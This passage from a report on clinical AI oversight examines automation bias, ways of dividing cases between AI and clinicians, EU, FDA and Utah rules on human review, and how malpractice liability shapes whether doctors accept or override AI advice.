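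If clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, the AI cannot influence it. They can then treat a disagreement as a warning that one of the answers is wrong. But people tend to defend an answer they have already given, which could raise f as well as c.

There is little evidence that judging before seeing the AI's answer helps. Jackson's review found only one study that varied the order. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, seeing GPT-4's analysis before rather than after giving their own answer made no clear difference for doctors. In one arm of Agarwal's experiment, radiologists read X-rays without the AI's predictions and then read the same X-rays with them, and there was no sign that order affected the quality of their diagnoses. Judging first still gives a hospital a record of what its clinicians would have done alone, which it can use to estimate c and f.

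Another option is to show the AI's advice only when it is likely to help. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, who proposed using the confidence of both the clinician and the AI to decide when to show it. In the radiology experiment, AI reduced errors by 10 percentage points when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. However, the experiment showed or hid the AI's advice without regard to confidence, and the figure comes from sorting the cases afterwards. The proposal still needs a trial in which confidence determines whether the clinician sees the advice.

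Such a system would have to ask clinicians how sure they are, case after case. Over time, they might also start to read its silence as agreement. The AI's stated confidence can mislead them too. In one study in Jackson's review, clinicians performed better overall when told how certain the AI was, but worse when the stated certainty was high.

A more direct approach is to warn clinicians about answers that look doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI, who diagnosed six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three pieces of advice contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each piece of advice, based on the average rating from three other LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw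 the advice alone (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

This is one of the few remedies supported by randomised evidence. It makes checking easier because a red light shows the doctor which answer to examine. But the planted errors may have been easier for other models to spot than an LLM's own mistakes, which models trained on similar text could share. The design also shifts doctors' reliance from one AI to three, and they may be even less likely to notice wrong advice when the light is green.

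### Dividing cases between AI and clinician

Clinicians could take only the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI, instead of reviewing everything. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It is confident in 700 of the 1,000 and gets 679 of those right. It gets only 221 of the other 300 right, while a clinician would get 240. If the AI decides the 700 and the clinician decides the 300, together they get 919 right. The reviewer in the first table, who checked all 1,000 answers from an equally accurate AI, ended with 860 right.

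Agarwal and colleagues used their radiologists' readings to work out the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI, taking into account the cost of the radiologists' time. They found that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction, because the radiologists were bad at combining that prediction with their own reading. If they had combined the two correctly, many more cases would have gone to radiologists with AI, so the result supports better training as well as separating the work.

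*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) came to a similar conclusion about acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure that doctors diagnose partly from chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate on the easier X-rays and the physicians on the difficult ones. When the AI read each X-ray first and passed the uncertain ones to physicians, the two together were more accurate than either alone. This worked because the AI was better than the physicians at flagging readings that might be wrong.

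More recent software may let AI take on a larger share of the work. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested a model that reads microscope slides of lung tissue. With its help, the accuracy of eight pathologists rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, so showing the AI's output to every pathologist can also work well. In a separate study of 1,357 patients at one hospital, they calculated that 68.8% of biopsies could skip a second review because the model's confidence was high enough. Its positive predictive value for those biopsies was 100%. For frozen sections, which pathologists examine while the surgeon waits, 83.0% could skip the second review, with a positive predictive value of 99.1%.

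Those are projections, and they assume that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy equally well elsewhere. If a new scanner made the model less accurate but no less confident, clinicians would not see the errors. MASAI reduced this risk by having a radiologist read every exam.

Dividing the work between clinicians and AI also changes what clinicians practise. Those who see only difficult cases may get better at them, or may lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. Random checks like those suggested for screening programmes could also keep clinicians practising on ordinary cases, if they read the sampled cases without seeing the AI's answer.

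## Rules that require a human reviewer

A hospital cannot divide work between clinicians and AI by error rates alone, because regulators limit what software may do without a clinician and courts decide who pays when a patient is harmed.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 deals with human oversight of those systems. Makers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, to a degree that matches the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

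- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Under a separate article, hospitals and other users have to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

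Most of the scan-reading and prediction tools in this report would count as high-risk, because the Act puts AI medical devices in that category if an outside body has to assess them before sale. European device law requires that assessment for nearly all software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The duties for high-risk systems usually don't apply to a general chatbot because its maker does not sell it for a medical purpose, even if millions of people use it for one.

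*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) correctly describes ongoing human oversight as a condition of using diagnostic AI under the Act, but this doesn't mean a person must check every result. Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor a system and step in. It requires people to confirm individual results only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. An autonomous eye test could therefore probably comply if someone monitored it and could stop it.

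Makers also have only a modest duty on automation bias. They must enable reviewers to stay aware of it, but the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness does little to prevent it.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to take effect in August 2027, but the EU has since delayed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which was in force by late July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties will now apply to high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among those products. The Act also names emergency triage systems among its stand-alone high-risk uses, for which the duties begin on December 2, 2027. In most cases,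 makers of systems already on the market will have to comply only if they change the design significantly.

### When the FDA leaves software to the clinician

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software can exempt it from regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
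2. It works from medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software.

The first condition keeps software that analyzes mammograms, retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions under FDA regulation. Sepsis alerts work from patient records, but the FDA (2026) also lists them as devices because clinicians must respond too urgently to review the basis for an alarm. Software that advises patients also remains a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. Programs that use written information to advise clinicians, such as those that suggest diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results, are the most likely to be exempt.

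To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers tell clinicians which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how it was developed and how well it performed in tests. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the condition, and is therefore a device, because doctors cannot see which parts of the patient's record it used or which of them led to the recommendation.

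The FDA revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, and corrected it slightly on January 29. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid regulation, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This policy can also cover some risk scores, such as a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

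The FDA also moved its discussion of urgent decisions and automation bias to the fourth condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's approach to urgent decisions is the same overall, and that the agency still has not defined "time critical". The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

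Cooley's lawyers object that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004, but experiments have since found the bias in radiologists and hospital doctors. Those experiments also show a weakness in the fourth condition, which depends on what the maker intends clinicians to be able to do. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but the exemption does not require a study showing that clinicians catch the software's errors. Jabbour's experiment with heatmaps suggests that giving clinicians a way to check the software may not be enough for them to catch its errors.

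The change on single recommendations may make this worse, because a doctor who gets one answer instead of a list of options can accept it without having to choose.

The FDA can also authorise a device for use without a clinician's check, as it did with the autonomous eye test. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In its discussion paper, the FDA considers how independently a device acts and how serious the effects of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Under a framework like this, the FDA could require more evidence from makers as clinicians do less of the checking.

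### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI make a treatment decision. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

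Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician.

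Human review decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| After that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement refers to the first 250 patients. Medical Economics (2026) instead reports that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter rule.

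The results so far come from the first phase. Over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. According to a review quoted by Human Progress, at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals. The software sent the 28% of cases it didn't recommend for renewal to a physician, and reviewers thought it was too cautious in about a third of them.

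According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. It also had no robust evidence of benefit. A licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, so these results do not show how safe the software is when it acts before human review.

The first phase is also too small to rule out rare dangers. If one renewal in 500 would seriously harm the patient, a review of 250 renewals would miss the problem about 60% of the time. A review of 1,250 would miss it only 8% of the time, but 1,000 of those patients would already have their prescriptions.

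The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that nobody had consulted it and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill at that stage. The state has since tightened its requirements on health records, clarified the terms on liability and removed one drug, according to slides from the State of Utah.

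In a second pilot, with a company called Legion, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short. But the state's slides also report that physicians agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed with each other. A 98% target may therefore be higher than two careful physicians would reach, though a reviewer could meet it by approving every decision without reading it.

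### Jurors and the doctor who disagreed

Doctors who review AI also have to consider how their decision would look in court. A team led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University tested this with mock juries in a study published in *NEJM AI*. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the two cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

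When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Fewer did so when the AI had missed it too, but Bettelheim does not say in the article how many fewer. Jurors were also less likely to rule against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI makes mistakes.

The error rate matters because a juror sees only the one flag that turned out to be right. If only 8% of flags are correct, as in the screening example at the start of this report, a reviewer who dismisses a flag is often using good judgement, but looks careless in a trial about a missed cancer that the AI had flagged.

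Bernstein worries that doctors will order extra scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. This legal pressure would discourage them from rejecting the AI's false alarms, the part of review that clinicians seem to do best. A radiologist who accepts every flag is safer in court, but more healthy patients have unnecessary tests.

Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, argues that a doctor who follows AI advice that departs from the accepted standard of care may also be in legal jeopardy, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). This risk could keep doctors from using AI when it might help most. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports that a model by Tinglong Dai and colleagues predicted doctors would be less likely to use AI when they are unsure how to treat a patient.

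So far, the danger is mostly anticipated. Anderson has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI, and mock jurors do not decide real cases. But fear of a lawsuit can change how doctors practise, even if none comes.

Bernstein's team has also found that a doctor who double-checks the AI's results may be less likely to lose a malpractice suit, because potential jurors are more likely to think the doctor met the duty of care. That gives hospitals a legal reason to add a second look. The finding doesn't show that a second look catches more errors, and the extra check takes up time that the software was supposed to save.

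### Hospitals and software makers

Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who wrote in 2025 that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology. The researchers attributed this to the doctor's apparent control over how the tool is used. A juror sees the doctor who made the final decision, even though the hospital may have chosen the product, set its threshold and decided how many cases each doctor reviews.

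Contracts can also leave the final decision to a clinician. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving software that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. One case does not settle the law, and Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Still, a statement that the clinician makes the final decision can help a developer avoid liability, much as a clinician's ability to review the software's advice can help the developer avoid FDA regulation. If the developer avoids both, the clinician is the main safeguard against the software's errors and also the person most exposed to liability for them.

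In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they use as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants manufacturers to carry insurance and publish performance data, and hospitals or insurers to be responsible for harm from AI products they require doctors to use.

A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would instead let a company hold a state licence to treat patients with AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that the company would have the same kind of legal relationship with the patient as any other provider, so an injured patient would have a clearer target for a legal claim than the reviewing doctor. But if the state took more than 90 days to decide, the company could automatically get a provisional licence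 based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

### Accountability or a convenient person to blame

Supporters of required review argue that a patient needs someone who is accountable for a decision and who knows things the software does not. The American College of Physicians makes this argument against the Utah pilot, pointing out that a doctor may notice a worsening illness or a drug complication when a patient requests a refill. A physician may also know that the patient has stopped taking the pills. The Kenyan clinical officer who heard a heart murmur after an AI alert used information that no software had.

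The argument against these rules is that review often makes someone responsible for an error they had no realistic chance of catching. For example, the AMA says a doctor may be unable to verify AI advice that sounds plausible but rests on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Gitau adds that hospitals often buy AI because specialists are scarce and short of time, and that these are the conditions in which people over-rely on it. Specialists may also lose skill as the software takes over routine cases.

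The evidence supports requiring review when the clinician has information the AI lacks and enough time and skill to use it. When the clinician has only the information the AI had and is less accurate than the AI, required review may still produce someone to hold accountable, but it gives the patient little protection. The AMA's proposed shield would address doctors' liability without improving review, because it could protect a doctor who never checked the AI's output as well as one who could not have known it was wrong.

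### What a rule would have to specify

The European, American and Utah rules cover different parts of the problem.

| | EU AI Act | FDA exemption | Utah's Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum, but reviewers must have support | Excludes urgent decisions | Review comes before the renewal only for the first 250 patients |
| Information | The system's abilities and limits, and help with interpreting its output | Inputs, development, test results and missing data | A log of each step in the AI's decision |
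| Authority | Power to override or stop the system | The clinician makes the decision | Physicians decide escalated cases, and pharmacists can escalate |
| Monitoring | Makers must monitor systems after sale | None under device rules | Monthly reports, including agreement rates |

None of these rules limits a reviewer's workload. A physician who approved 60 renewals an hour would have one minute per renewal to repeat the eight checks that Doctronic's software makes. A useful rule would limit how many cases one person may review, based on tests of how long a real check takes.

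The reviewer also needs information from outside the AI's output. In Utah that means the patient's health record, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to require access to it. Gitau recommends that software show its confidence, make it easy to disagree and require clinicians to record their confirmation. A recorded confirmation helps only if the clinician has done the check, so it should include a reason or a finding, at least for a sample of cases.

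Formal authority to overrule the AI is of limited use if clinicians face legal risk for using it. Bernstein's results suggest that informing courts of the tool's false alarm rate would be an inexpensive way to protect them. Hospitals could also accept liability when a clinician overrules the software for a documented medical reason.

Monitoring is the hardest part because a high agreement rate can mean either that the software is good or that reviewers are inattentive. A hospital has to use confirmed outcomes to find the AI's errors, then count how many the reviewers caught. Estimating the share caught to within ten percentage points requires about 100 AI errors. If the software is right 95% of the time, that means about 2,000 cases with confirmed outcomes, more than many clinics could collect. The duty would therefore be better assigned to makers or hospital networks, which can pool cases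 from many sites. If they found that reviewers caught almost none of the errors, regulators could assess the software as an autonomous product and hold its maker or the hospital responsible for its mistakes.
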